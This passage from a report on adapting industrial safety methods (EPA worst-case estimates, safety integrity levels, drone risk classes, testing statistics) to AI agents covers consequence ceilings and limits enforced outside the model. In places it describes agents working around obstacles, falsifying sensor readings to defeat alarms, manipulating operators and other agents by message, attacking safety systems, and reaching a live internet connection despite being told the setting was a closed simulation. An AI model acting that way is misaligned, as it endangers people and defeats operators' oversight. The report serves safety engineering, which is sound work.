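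Most plants must also analyse alternative scenarios, accidents more likely than the worst case, such as a split hose or an overfilled tank. For these scenarios, the company may assume typical weather and count the effect of active controls, provided the controls would still work despite the event that triggered the release.

The worst-case estimate affects how strictly the EPA regulates the plant. A process qualifies for the lightest of three sets of duties if its worst-case circle does not reach any place where the public could be exposed, it has had no accident with serious off-site effects in the past five years, and the company has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. The proposal for AI agents similarly allows more freedom when the possible harm is smaller, although the EPA also requires that there be no recent serious accidents.

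### When an AI system is the active control

An AI controller uses electricity to detect and respond to problems, so it would seem to be an active control under the EPA's definitions. The worst-case circle would then be the same size whether the plant used an excellent model or a poor one. Adding a second model to monitor the first would not shrink the circle. Having a human operator approve every command would not shrink it either, because the definition of active mitigation includes anything that needs human input.

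The EPA's worst case is stricter than a consequence ceiling, which counts limits that are in force. The EPA's worst case would ignore an interlock that cuts off a reactor's feed at a set temperature, because the interlock needs power. The ceiling can include it if the agent cannot defeat it. The EPA's test for alternative scenarios fits the ceiling better. Under that test, a control counts if it survives the event that triggered the release, which here is the agent's own misbehaviour. An interlock with its own sensor and wiring would pass, but a shut-off valve that closes only on the agent's command would not.

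Two of the EPA's allowances are risky when an agent runs the plant. One is for administrative controls, meaning written procedures. A company with a written rule to keep a tank no more than half full may use that smaller quantity in its worst-case estimate. But if the agent also orders the chemicals, it might ignore the rule. The company should count the rule only if something outside the agent enforces it, such as an overflow pipe at the halfway mark or a supplier that refuses larger orders.

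The EPA's other allowance is that a company need not add together the contents of two vessels joined by a closed valve. But if the agent can open the valve, the estimate should include the contents of both. Passive barriers need the same check, since an earth bank will not contain a spill if the agent can open its drain.

A company could report two estimates of the worst-case harm for each agent, one with no active controls and one with the controls that the agent cannot defeat. The gap between them shows how much depends on those controls working.

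### How much harm could a fuel tanker do?

The EPA's rule does not cover chemicals in transit, but its method can still be applied to a tanker. A 36-tonne truck at 65 mph, or about 29 metres per second, has a kinetic energy of

½ × 36,000 kg × (29 m/s)² ≈ 15 million joules, or 15 megajoules

Petrol releases about 32 megajoules per litre when it burns, so a load of 34,000 litres holds roughly 1.1 million megajoules, more than 70,000 times the kinetic energy of the moving truck. Slowing the truck to 30 mph would remove nearly four-fifths of its kinetic energy and make a rupture less likely, but it would not reduce the energy in the cargo.

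Stored energy still greatly overstates the likely harm, because a hazard does not always lead to harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) sets out the steps between the two, as given in the machinery safety standard ISO 12100. A hazard, such as a full tank, becomes a hazardous situation only when someone is exposed to it, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. For the tanker to cause the worst explosion, the tank has to rupture, the petrol has to evaporate and mix with air in the right proportions, and something has to ignite the cloud while people are near. Much of the fuel would more probably burn as a pool over minutes, and a lot of the heat would go upwards.

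The EPA's method allows for some of this. For a flammable liquid, it counts only the part that evaporates within ten minutes towards the explosion. For a flammable gas, if the company uses a model based on equivalent amounts of TNT, the EPA assumes that 10 percent of the available energy goes into the blast. Suppose that a tenth of the petrol evaporates within ten minutes and that, as with flammable gases, 10 percent of the vapour's energy goes into the blast.

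| What the estimate counts | Energy, in megajoules |
|---|---|
| The moving truck | 15 |
| A tenth of the petrol evaporates, and 10 percent of its energy goes into the blast | 11,000 |
| All the petrol evaporates, and 10 percent of its energy goes into the blast | 110,000 |
| All the energy in the petrol | 1,100,000 |

The highest and lowest petrol estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the area and number of people affected differ by less. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so a blast with 100 times the energy reaches that pressure less than five times as far away. It affects about 20 times the area, and about 20 times as many people if they are evenly spread.

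The truck's location can matter even more than how much fuel explodes. If all the petrol spilled and spread to a depth of one centimetre, which the EPA assumes for toxic liquids on smooth ground, it would cover 3,400 square metres, about half a football pitch. With one person for every 50 square metres, 68 people would be standing in it. In a packed street market, with one person for every 2 square metres, there would be 1,700. These figures are rough, because many people would escape before the fuel caught fire and heat would burn others outside the pool. Even so, keeping the truck off crowded streets can lower the worst-case harm as much as reducing its load, if the driving software cannot override the restriction.

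### Drones: a ceiling based on injury tests

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how severely a small drone flown over people may be able to injure someone, and researchers have tested drones against this limit. Under the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), a Category 2 drone must not be able to injure anyone as severely as a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy on impact. That is about 15 joules, roughly the energy of a 1.5-kilogram brick after a one-metre fall, and a millionth of the tanker's kinetic energy. The limit for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds, or 34 joules, but these drones may not fly over open-air crowds and, outside restricted sites, may not hover over bystanders. The FAA thus allows a more severe possible injury when fewer people are exposed.

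The limits refer to injury because energy alone predicts injury poorly. Researchers funded by the FAA ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 drones and other objects, using crash-test dummies and later human cadavers. They found that drones bend and break on impact, so less of their energy reaches the person. From their data, the FAA calculated that a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, could hit someone at a certain angle with 130 foot-pounds of energy and do no more harm than a rigid object with 11. However, small changes in the angle or point of impact greatly changed how much energy was transferred, so a test in one position does not establish the worst case.

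Several critics said the FAA had ignored how likely a drone was to crash. The agency replied that it judges an aircraft's reliability through airworthiness certification, which these drones do not need. It therefore kept the injury limits for uncertified drones and added a fourth category for certified ones. A drone's owner can either limit the injury it could cause or prove that it is reliable. Companies could have the same choice with AI agents.

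Regulators cannot determine how much injury is acceptable from measurements alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency urged the FAA to allow 80 joules, as Europe does for one class of drone. The FAA refused because the European limit comes with design requirements, such as structural and navigation standards, that the FAA's rule lacks.

### Rockets: leaving out the least likely losses

Companies that launch rockets from the United States must insure against their maximum probable loss, which the eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions* defines as the greatest loss "reasonably expected" from a launch or re-entry. A loss to the public counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For government property and personnel, the cut-off is one in 100,000. A company therefore does not have to insure against a rocket falling on a full stadium if the chance of that is less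 than one in ten million.

In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) explains how it calculates the figure. A computer simulates thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable way the vehicle could fail at each point in the flight. For each accident, it predicts where debris will land and how many people the debris will kill or seriously injure. Adding up the probabilities gives the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA then finds the largest number of casualties that is still likely enough to count and converts it to dollars. When it wrote the report, it valued each casualty at $3 million.

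Until 2015, the FAA used a simpler method that multiplied the area at risk from debris by the population density there. This gave conservative estimates that did not always match the actual risks, and it worked badly for small rockets launched in remote areas.

The figure limits the insurance a company must buy, but the harm can exceed it. No company has to buy more than $500 million of cover for claims by the public. If Congress approves, the government pays claims above the insured amount, up to a further sum that was about $3 billion in 2016. The company is responsible for anything beyond that.

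Applying the same method to an AI agent would require a probability for each way it could misbehave. AISI saw no incidents in 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of one in fifteen, so nobody can say which misbehaviours have a probability below one in ten million.

### Small actions and identical copies

An agent's small actions may together do a great deal of harm. If one agent controls 100,000 home heaters of 2 kilowatts each, switching one on barely affects the grid, but switching them all on at once adds 200 megawatts to demand and could overload a local grid. The estimate therefore has to include the combined effect of everything the agent could do before the next check.

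The EPA's worst case is based on a single vessel, so its *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* says that companies need not model how one release might compound another. The consultancy Primatech reports that the EPA has asked whether the single-vessel basis is right for small vessels stored together, such as gas cylinders in a rack, and whether counting everything in one place would better represent the true worst case.

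Counting only one vessel makes some sense when vessels fail for separate reasons, such as a cracked weld in one and a corroded pipe in another. But if the same model controls every vessel, a single flaw could open all of them. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this for a fleet of agents and calculated how much money per agent a company would need to cover losses in all but the worst 1 percent of cases.

| Fleet | Money needed per agent | Total |
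|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 agents that fail independently | $153 | about $39,000 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 | about $200,000 |

When agents fail independently, good luck with some offsets bad luck with others, so each needs far less cover than an agent on its own. A fleet that shares a model needs about five times as much cover per agent as an independent fleet, and beyond a certain size, adding agents no longer lowers the cover needed per agent. These figures are illustrative, and the gap would change under a different assumption about how strongly the agents' failures are linked.

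A consequence ceiling would be higher still, because it assumes that every copy fails in the most harmful way possible. For 256 tankers, the ceiling is 256 times the worst-case harm from one, unless they cannot all cause that harm together. For example, they might share one depot and have only ten trucks on the road at a time. A company can therefore lower the fleet's ceiling by limiting how many copies may act at once.

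### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose a building has two cleaning robots, one that can dispense bleach and one that can dispense an acidic descaler. Together the robots could produce chlorine gas, which forms when bleach and acid mix. But each is reasonably safe alone, so an inspector who checked them separately would approve both.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that this can happen whenever an outcome requires two or more capabilities at once. The proof needs only three elements, which here would be bleach, acid and chlorine gas, plus the rule that the first two produce the third. Spera acknowledges that engineers already knew of such effects in other fields. For AI agents, it means that approving components one by one cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe. If someone has written down all the rules for how capabilities combine, a computer can find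 everything the system could reach. It starts with the permissions granted, adds whatever they make possible together, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is only as good as the list of rules, and nobody has a complete list for an agent with open internet access.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, are safe alone but dangerous together. The study examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a safety check. In a typical dangerous pair, one skill reads files and the other sends data over the internet, so an agent with both could leak private files. An automatic scanner flagged 22 percent of the pairs. After people reviewed a sample, Wang and colleagues judged about 18 percent of the scanner's matches to be real risks, and they project that about 4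 percent of all pairs, or 8,600, are dangerous.

They also tested whether models would use such combinations. When asked to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Models complied most often when no skills were installed, so the skills did not make them more willing. The consequence ceiling would still be the same for all three models.

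Some permissions let an agent obtain or grant other permissions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of agents' actions partly by whether they give someone else standing access. It reserves its top grade for sequences in which each harmful step is worse than the last, such as copying data out and then deleting the original. An agent that can create accounts should therefore have a ceiling at least as high as that of the most powerful account it can create.

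### Effects that pass through people and other agents

An agent that can only send messages may still cause physical harm if someone believes them. For example, it could message the operator of a chlorine plant and claim that a valve needs to be opened for a test. One way to estimate the harm is to treat each person the agent can message as another actuator, limited by what that person has the authority and means to do. The operator's training and a required second signature make the harm less likely, but a cautious estimate leaves them out, just as the EPA leaves out active controls.

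The estimate becomes much harder when messages spread. Suppose each agent that goes wrong causes, on average, m others to go wrong. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 / (1 − m)

The total is 2 agents when m is 0.5, and 10 when m is 0.9. When m is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the only sure limit is the number of agents that exist. Nagaraj and Lee add together the m values for two routes, technical connections and persuasion. If each route has an m of 0.6, either alone would lead to 2.5 failures on average, but their combined m is 1.2, so the failures can keep spreading. If m for persuasion alone reaches 1, cutting the technical connections will not contain the outbreak. People can also pass on a false message, and nobody can determine m for a message that has not yet been written.

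### Worst conceivable or worst credible?

If the worst case can be any physically possible outcome, almost any agent with an email account could conceivably start a war. A company that used this standard would have to give its calendar assistant the same rating as its tankers, so the rating would be useless for deciding which to restrict.

The worst credible outcome leaves out chains of events that are too unlikely to plan for. Regulators decide what is too unlikely by convention. The EPA assumes a release from one vessel in nearly still air, and the FAA excludes events less likely than one in ten million. Actual accidents can be worse than either convention allows for, as when a fire spreads from one tank to the next.

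For AI agents, a reasonable convention would be to treat misbehaviour as certain and exclude only coincidences that the agent cannot influence, such as an earthquake during a delivery. This avoids guessing how often a model misbehaves, but it requires counting any coincidence that the agent could arrange. For example, a tanker making random trips through a city might pass a stadium just as the crowd comes out once in a million journeys, but software that chooses the route and departure time could make this happen on the first journey.

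Even with that convention, some harms have no credible numerical estimate. A tank or a bank balance can run out, and a blast weakens with distance, so their effects have a calculable limit. A virus multiplies, so the quantity in a vial is a poor guide to how many people it could infect. Political influence has no natural unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists factors that shape an AI system's effective power, including its cognitive capabilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination with others, but gives no formula for converting them into a number.

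If a company cannot set a credible ceiling on the harm an agent could cause, it should record that rather than invent one. It can then narrow the agent's access until it can estimate a figure. For example, an agent that can email anyone has no credible ceiling. But suppose it can write only to three purchasing clerks, and the bank limits each clerk to spending $1,000 a week. The agent could then trick them into wasting at most $3,000 a week, provided that they cannot pass its messages on to anyone with a larger budget.

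## How much proof of safety should each level of harm require?

After a company estimates the worst harm an agent could do, it has to decide how sure it needs to be that this harm won't happen. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and drones first decide how often they could tolerate an accident of a given severity, then ask for evidence that it will happen less often than that.

Aviation has the best-known scale. American and European regulators sort failures in an airliner's systems by the severity of their effects, and their guidance gives a maximum acceptable rate for each category.

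| Effect of the failure | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as a little extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major, such as discomfort or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, and allowed each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. An AI system that could crash an airliner on its own would have trouble meeting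 this rule even if it had never failed.

### Working out how good a safeguard must be

Chemical plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), grades from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work when needed. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the reliability range for each grade.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
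| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These figures suit a device that acts only when something goes wrong, such as the interlock on a reactor's feed. Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to find which grade a plant needs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes this method in an annex to IEC 61511, its safety standard for process plants. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident even if the controller and the other safeguards fail. The analysis multiplies how often something goes wrong by each layer's chance of failing.

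Take the agent that runs a chemical reactor, with invented figures. It issues a dangerous command 0.5 times a year. An alarm then calls an operator, who fails to stop the accident 1 time in 10. A relief valve should release the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. The rate of accidents is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years

The owner has decided to tolerate one such accident in a million years. One more safeguard has to close the gap, and its chance of failing can be at most

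0.000001 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.002

That is 2 failures in 1,000, which falls within SIL 2. The grade alone is not enough, because a device that fails 9 times in 1,000 is also SIL 2 and would let the reactor explode four or five times as often as the owner will tolerate.

Small changes to the story change the answer a great deal.

| The reactor | The last safeguard may fail | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 times in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
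| The alarm gets its readings from the agent | 2 times in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| The agent can also disable the relief valve | 2 times in a million | Beyond SIL 4 |
| The worst accident is a minor injury, tolerable once in 1,000 years | Always | None needed |

In the second row, an agent that reports false temperatures also defeats the alarm, so the alarm no longer counts. The third row requires a device more reliable than any grade covers. In the last row, the alarm and the valve already provide enough protection. A less dangerous reactor needs less proof, so buying one may be cheaper than buying a better safeguard. IEC (2003) similarly tells engineers to consider a safer process or more layers when an analysis calls for SIL 4, because plants struggle to maintain such high performance for years. According to *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers*, by the safety consultancy Kenexis,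 the 2016 edition goes further and requires a plant that relies on its instruments and controls for a 10,000-fold reduction in risk to do more hazard analysis and look for safer designs.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are rare and random. Suppose the last safeguard fails only by breaking unnoticed and staying broken until the next inspection. A failure chance of 0.002 then means it is out of action for about 17 hours a year. A controller that errs once every two years will probably not err during those hours, but an agent that sent a dangerous command every hour would. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a safeguard as rarely used only if the plant needs it no more than once a year. If the plant needs it more often, engineers must state its reliability in dangerous failures per hour, which is a harder test to pass.

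### How much credit an AI controller gets

Plants already have ordinary control systems, the computers that hold temperatures and flows where the operators want them. IEC gives these systems very little credit for safety, and limits it in two ways, unless they are built to its safety standards.

In the first case, the controller could cause an accident. However well it has performed, engineers must not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In the second, the controller acts as a safeguard, for example by closing a valve when the pressure rises. Its risk reduction factor must then be below 10, which is too low for SIL 1.

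The current edition keeps both limits. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* adds that no accident scenario may include more than two such credits, and that a "hot standby", a second computer ready to take over, does not count as redundancy. Another Kenexis episode explains that a company claiming its controller fails less than once in 100,000 hours is in effect declaring it a SIL 1 safety system, and must design and test it as one.

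The IEC wrote these limits for conventional controllers, whose engineers can at least read the program, so it would be odd to trust an AI agent more. Under the same limits, a company could not use a model's test scores to justify assuming a lower rate of dangerous commands. Adding a second model to check the first would reduce the risk by less than a factor of 10, and not at all if both models had the same flaw.

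Human approval adds only a little more protection. In its guidance, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best if the company has taken exceptional care with training, alarms and instructions. If an agent just meets the limit of one dangerous command in about 11 years and a typical operator checks its work, the reactor would have an accident about every 114 years. To reach one accident in a million years, other safeguards would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of almost 9,000, which would take a SIL 3 device.

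The failure rate of one in 11 years may also be far too low, because it describes a machine that breaks down, and several agents in 2026 actively worked around obstacles. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a separate assessment of deliberate attacks on a plant's safety systems. If the controller is an agent with network access, the agent itself could be the attacker in that assessment.

### Drones: more proof over more people

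Drone regulators use a method similar to the one proposed for AI agents. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), and EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the SORA steps for operators in the European Union. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours for any drone in any location. A heavy drone over a city has to be much more reliable than a small one over a field to meet that target, so its operator has to provide more proof of safety.

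The operator first looks up a ground risk class. This is part of the full table in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*.

| People per square km | Up to 1 m wide and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

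Each tenfold rise in population density adds one class, and so does each step up in the drone's size and speed. The operator can lower the class with measures that make a death less likely once the drone is out of control. For example, the class drops by one if the drone is too light to break through a roof, unless it flies over large open-air crowds. If the class is still above 7, SORA no longer applies and the drone needs certification, much like a conventional aircraft.

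The final class and the risk of hitting another aircraft together determine one of six assurance levels, from I to VI. The level sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, crew and human error. It also sets the proof required for each objective. Low assurance requires only the operator's own declaration, medium assurance requires supporting evidence, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check that evidence.

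A company could apply this graded approach to AI agents. It would accept its own engineers' judgment that an agent in a locked test cell is safe, ask for test results if the agent could hurt bystanders, and bring in an outside assessor if the agent controlled a reactor near a town.

SORA's weakness is that its result depends on the size of the squares on the population map. In Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, the drone operator FlyingBasket points out that a more detailed map can make an area look more crowded. Suppose 400 people live in one block of flats in an otherwise empty square kilometre. With one-kilometre squares, the density is 400 people per square kilometre and a small drone is in class 4. With 200-metre squares, the square containing the flats has a density of 10,000, which puts the same flight in class 6. Anyone who counts the people within reach of an AI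 agent will also have to choose how finely to divide the area.

JARUS leaves out financial loss, privacy and dangerous goods, so a drone carrying explosives or hazardous medical samples needs a separate approval. It recommends checking drones that fly together, as in a light show, for faults that could bring them all down.

### What testing can prove

Suppose a company has driven its AI-controlled trucks for 500,000 miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

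e^(−rn)

If a company's vehicles drive n miles without a fatal crash, the company can be 95 percent confident that their rate of fatal crashes is below about 3 divided by n per mile. At that rate, the vehicles would have only a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash. After 500,000 miles, the limit is about 6 fatal crashes per million miles.

According to federal crash statistics, large trucks in the United States have been involved in 1.5 to 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in recent years, whoever was at fault. The company's upper limit is 300 to 400 times as high. Its trucks are probably much safer than that, but the mileage doesn't prove it. Even a truck a hundred times as dangerous as the average would have about a 40 percent chance of covering 500,000 miles without a fatal crash. To show that its trucks are no worse than average, the company would need 150 to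 200 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 15 to 20 years to cover that distance.

The same rule of three shows how much testing each target above would need if nothing goes wrong during the tests.

| Claim | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| SIL 1, at most 1 failure in 10 uses | About 30 uses |
| SIL 2, at most 1 in 100 | About 300 uses |
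| SIL 3, at most 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 uses |
| SIL 4, at most 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 uses |
| Ordinary controller, 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner, 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A company can test an interlock 300 times in a week. It can also collect 34 years of experience with an AI agent in four months by running 100 copies side by side. No one can collect as much evidence as the bottom row requires.

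*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the low failure rates that aviation requires. It also rejected the remedy of running several independently written programs and using the majority output, because the programs may share mistakes and proving that they don't would take just as much testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

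Aviation authorities require stricter software development methods as the consequences of a fault get worse, with full traceability from each requirement to the code and its tests. They don't ask for a failure rate for the software. This approach largely can't be used for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line.

Developers can learn more from the same mileage by counting events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries or emergency braking. This helps as long as the mistakes that lead to rare disasters also cause these more common events. But a truck might brake perfectly for years and then fail to recognize an overturned tanker, a failure that developers could not have predicted by counting emergency stops.

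Testing can therefore justify autonomy when the possible harm is small, because a fairly high failure rate is then tolerable. For the reactor, it makes more sense to prove that the interlock is reliable than to prove that the agent is. The interlock needs to fail no more than 2 times in 1,000, so about 1,500 successful trials would be enough, and engineers can also take it apart and examine it. The agent needs no further proof of safety, provided it cannot interfere with the interlock.

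### Utah's acne pilot

Some permissions widen in stages as evidence accumulates, including California's permits for driverless vehicles and a pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026. In the Utah pilot, Nolla Health, a New York company, offers adults an app that diagnoses acne from a questionnaire and a face scan and issues a first prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of the three stages.

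| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two of them approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ABC quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly in the second stage and monthly reviews of a 10 percent sample in the third. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the reviews are daily in the second stage and weekly in the third.

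The difference matters because mistakes accumulate between reviews. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets ten wrong. A random 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. By the time a reviewer finds one, patients may have used the wrong cream for weeks.

Passing the hurdles between stages is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be 3 percent. Two physicians approved each of those prescriptions, so the absence of harm is partly due to their review. The agreement rate is better evidence about the system itself, but with 95 agreements out of 100, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10 percent. Nolla says that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Neither figure shows how serious the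 disagreements were.

The pilot is reasonable because the system can prescribe only from a short list of treatments approved in advance, all applied to the skin, and does not treat severe acne. As long as that limit holds, the system cannot prescribe isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects, whatever mistakes it makes. Most creams are likely to do nothing worse than irritate the skin. The worst credible outcome is that the system treats a skin cancer as a pimple and delays the diagnosis. The list of permitted drugs does not prevent that mistake, so the reviews are still needed.

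The state also keeps the limits fixed while supervision loosens. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) restricts the company to the services described in its proposal for 12 months. Any amendment needs written approval signed by all parties, so a good record with creams would not by itself let the system start prescribing pills. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives it a reason to be careful beyond any testing requirement.

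It is still unclear whether Utah can authorise all this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review.

### Does a safe record survive a change?

Safety engineers accept a good record as evidence, but only in narrow circumstances. For a component that has already worked elsewhere, IEC requires enough experience with it and proof that it performed well in similar conditions. The company must identify any differences between the old and new conditions and show by analysis and testing that they are unlikely to cause failures. It must also consider functions that nobody used before, since they could interfere with the new job. JARUS is equally strict about drones. Many small drones have flown safely under the simplest rules,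 but an operator who wants to fly in riskier places cannot automatically count that record as evidence.

When an AI agent moves to more dangerous equipment, its safety record may not transfer, and the greater possible harm requires a longer record. Suppose an agent has controlled a small flask for 30,000 hours without a dangerous command. With 95 percent confidence, its rate of dangerous commands is no higher than one in 10,000 hours, or about 0.9 a year. If each mistake wastes $20 of chemicals, that is ample proof of safety. Even if the record transferred perfectly to the reactor, where a mistake could kill someone, the same rate would require a last safeguard that fails less than about once in 900 uses.

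The agent's record with the flask also wouldn't transfer perfectly to a large reactor. A flask has more surface for its volume, so it loses heat faster. The agent might have cut the coolant too early a thousand times in the flask without any noticeable effect, and the record would list all of those as successes.

An update to the model raises a different difficulty, because the new version may behave differently even if the equipment stays the same. Suppose testing has shown that the old version makes a dangerous mistake no more than once in 100,000 hours. The company believes there is a 99 percent chance that the update is just as good and a 1 percent chance that it makes such mistakes once in 1,000 hours. The expected rate is

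0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002

That is twice the old rate. If the chance of a bad update is 10 percent, the rate becomes eleven times the old one. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that the update is bad, and another year of data on the old version would not reduce that risk.

How much doubt is reasonable depends on the change. Replacing the model justifies more doubt than fixing a typo in an agent's instructions, although even small changes to instructions can alter what a model does. Differences between models give some reason for caution, since someone who had tested only the five models that behaved well in AISI's evaluation would have had a poor idea of what to expect from Claude Mythos 5.

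A company can rerun its old tests on each new version, which catches the mistakes it already knows how to look for. It can also return the agent to an earlier stage of supervision after each update. For a system like Nolla's, that would mean approving every prescription in advance for another 100 patients, which is practical for acne but would be tedious for a model that changes every month. If a hard limit outside the model, such as an interlock, has passed 1,500 trials, those results remain valid after the company replaces the agent, although someone must check that the new agent cannot find a way around it.

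### AI in safety standards

Safety standards have traditionally kept AI out of the devices that prevent accidents. IEC's general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. In its 2003 standard for process plants, IEC let companies qualify some programmable safety controllers for SIL 2 based on past use, but only if the controllers used no AI and could not reconfigure themselves while running.

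More recent work allows for AI but sorts it by role. *Functional safety and AI systems*, technical report 5469, published by IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2024, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that only helps engineers develop one. It puts AI outside the safety function into separate categories, depending on whether it could affect that function indirectly. The reactor agent would be in the least demanding category only if it could neither tamper with the interlock nor wear it out by triggering it constantly.

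The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For the third, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. A large language model would probably fall into the third class, because its faults are so hard to trace. The report offers only guidance, but a planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

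In *Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024), ISO asks car and truck manufacturers to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and to keep monitoring the AI after release. If they retrain the model or change its data, they have to check whether the argument still holds. If a manufacturer replaces its model every four months, even a fleet of 100 trucks driving day and night would finish its 300,000 hours of testing just as the next version arrived.

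## How can a limit be enforced when the AI system errs?

An interlock's test results remain valid when a company replaces its AI model. A software check between the AI and the equipment is meant to have the same advantage, but *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such checks does not preserve it. A company therefore has to establish that its own limit is independent of the model.

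To count towards a consequence ceiling, a limit should meet three conditions:

- The AI system cannot change it or switch it off.
- It shares no common-cause failure with the AI system, such as a faulty sensor that misleads both.
- If it breaks or loses power, it leaves the equipment in a safe state.

Engineers can enforce a limit in seven ways, listed roughly from strongest to weakest: leave an actuator out, limit the machine physically, add an interlock, let a simpler controller take over, check each command in software, cap the total change, or ask a person to approve. A well-protected plant uses several of these at once.

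### Leaving the actuator out

An agent that can read a reactor's temperature but has no connection to its valves cannot open them, whatever it outputs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) favours systems that push data out of a plant's network to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.) A plant can enforce this one-way flow with a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

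A company can also connect some actuators and leave out others. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings on a real plant that dries and cools air for a test chamber. Twice, an agent tried to change a setpoint (a controller's target value) that the plant did not make writable. Both commands failed before reaching the software meant to check them.

This method fails when someone connects the actuator later, or when it was connected all along. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions described a closed simulation, but the internet connection was live. An engineer should therefore try to send a command from the agent's account and confirm that nothing happens. Even without actuators, an agent can give bad advice, which an operator may follow.

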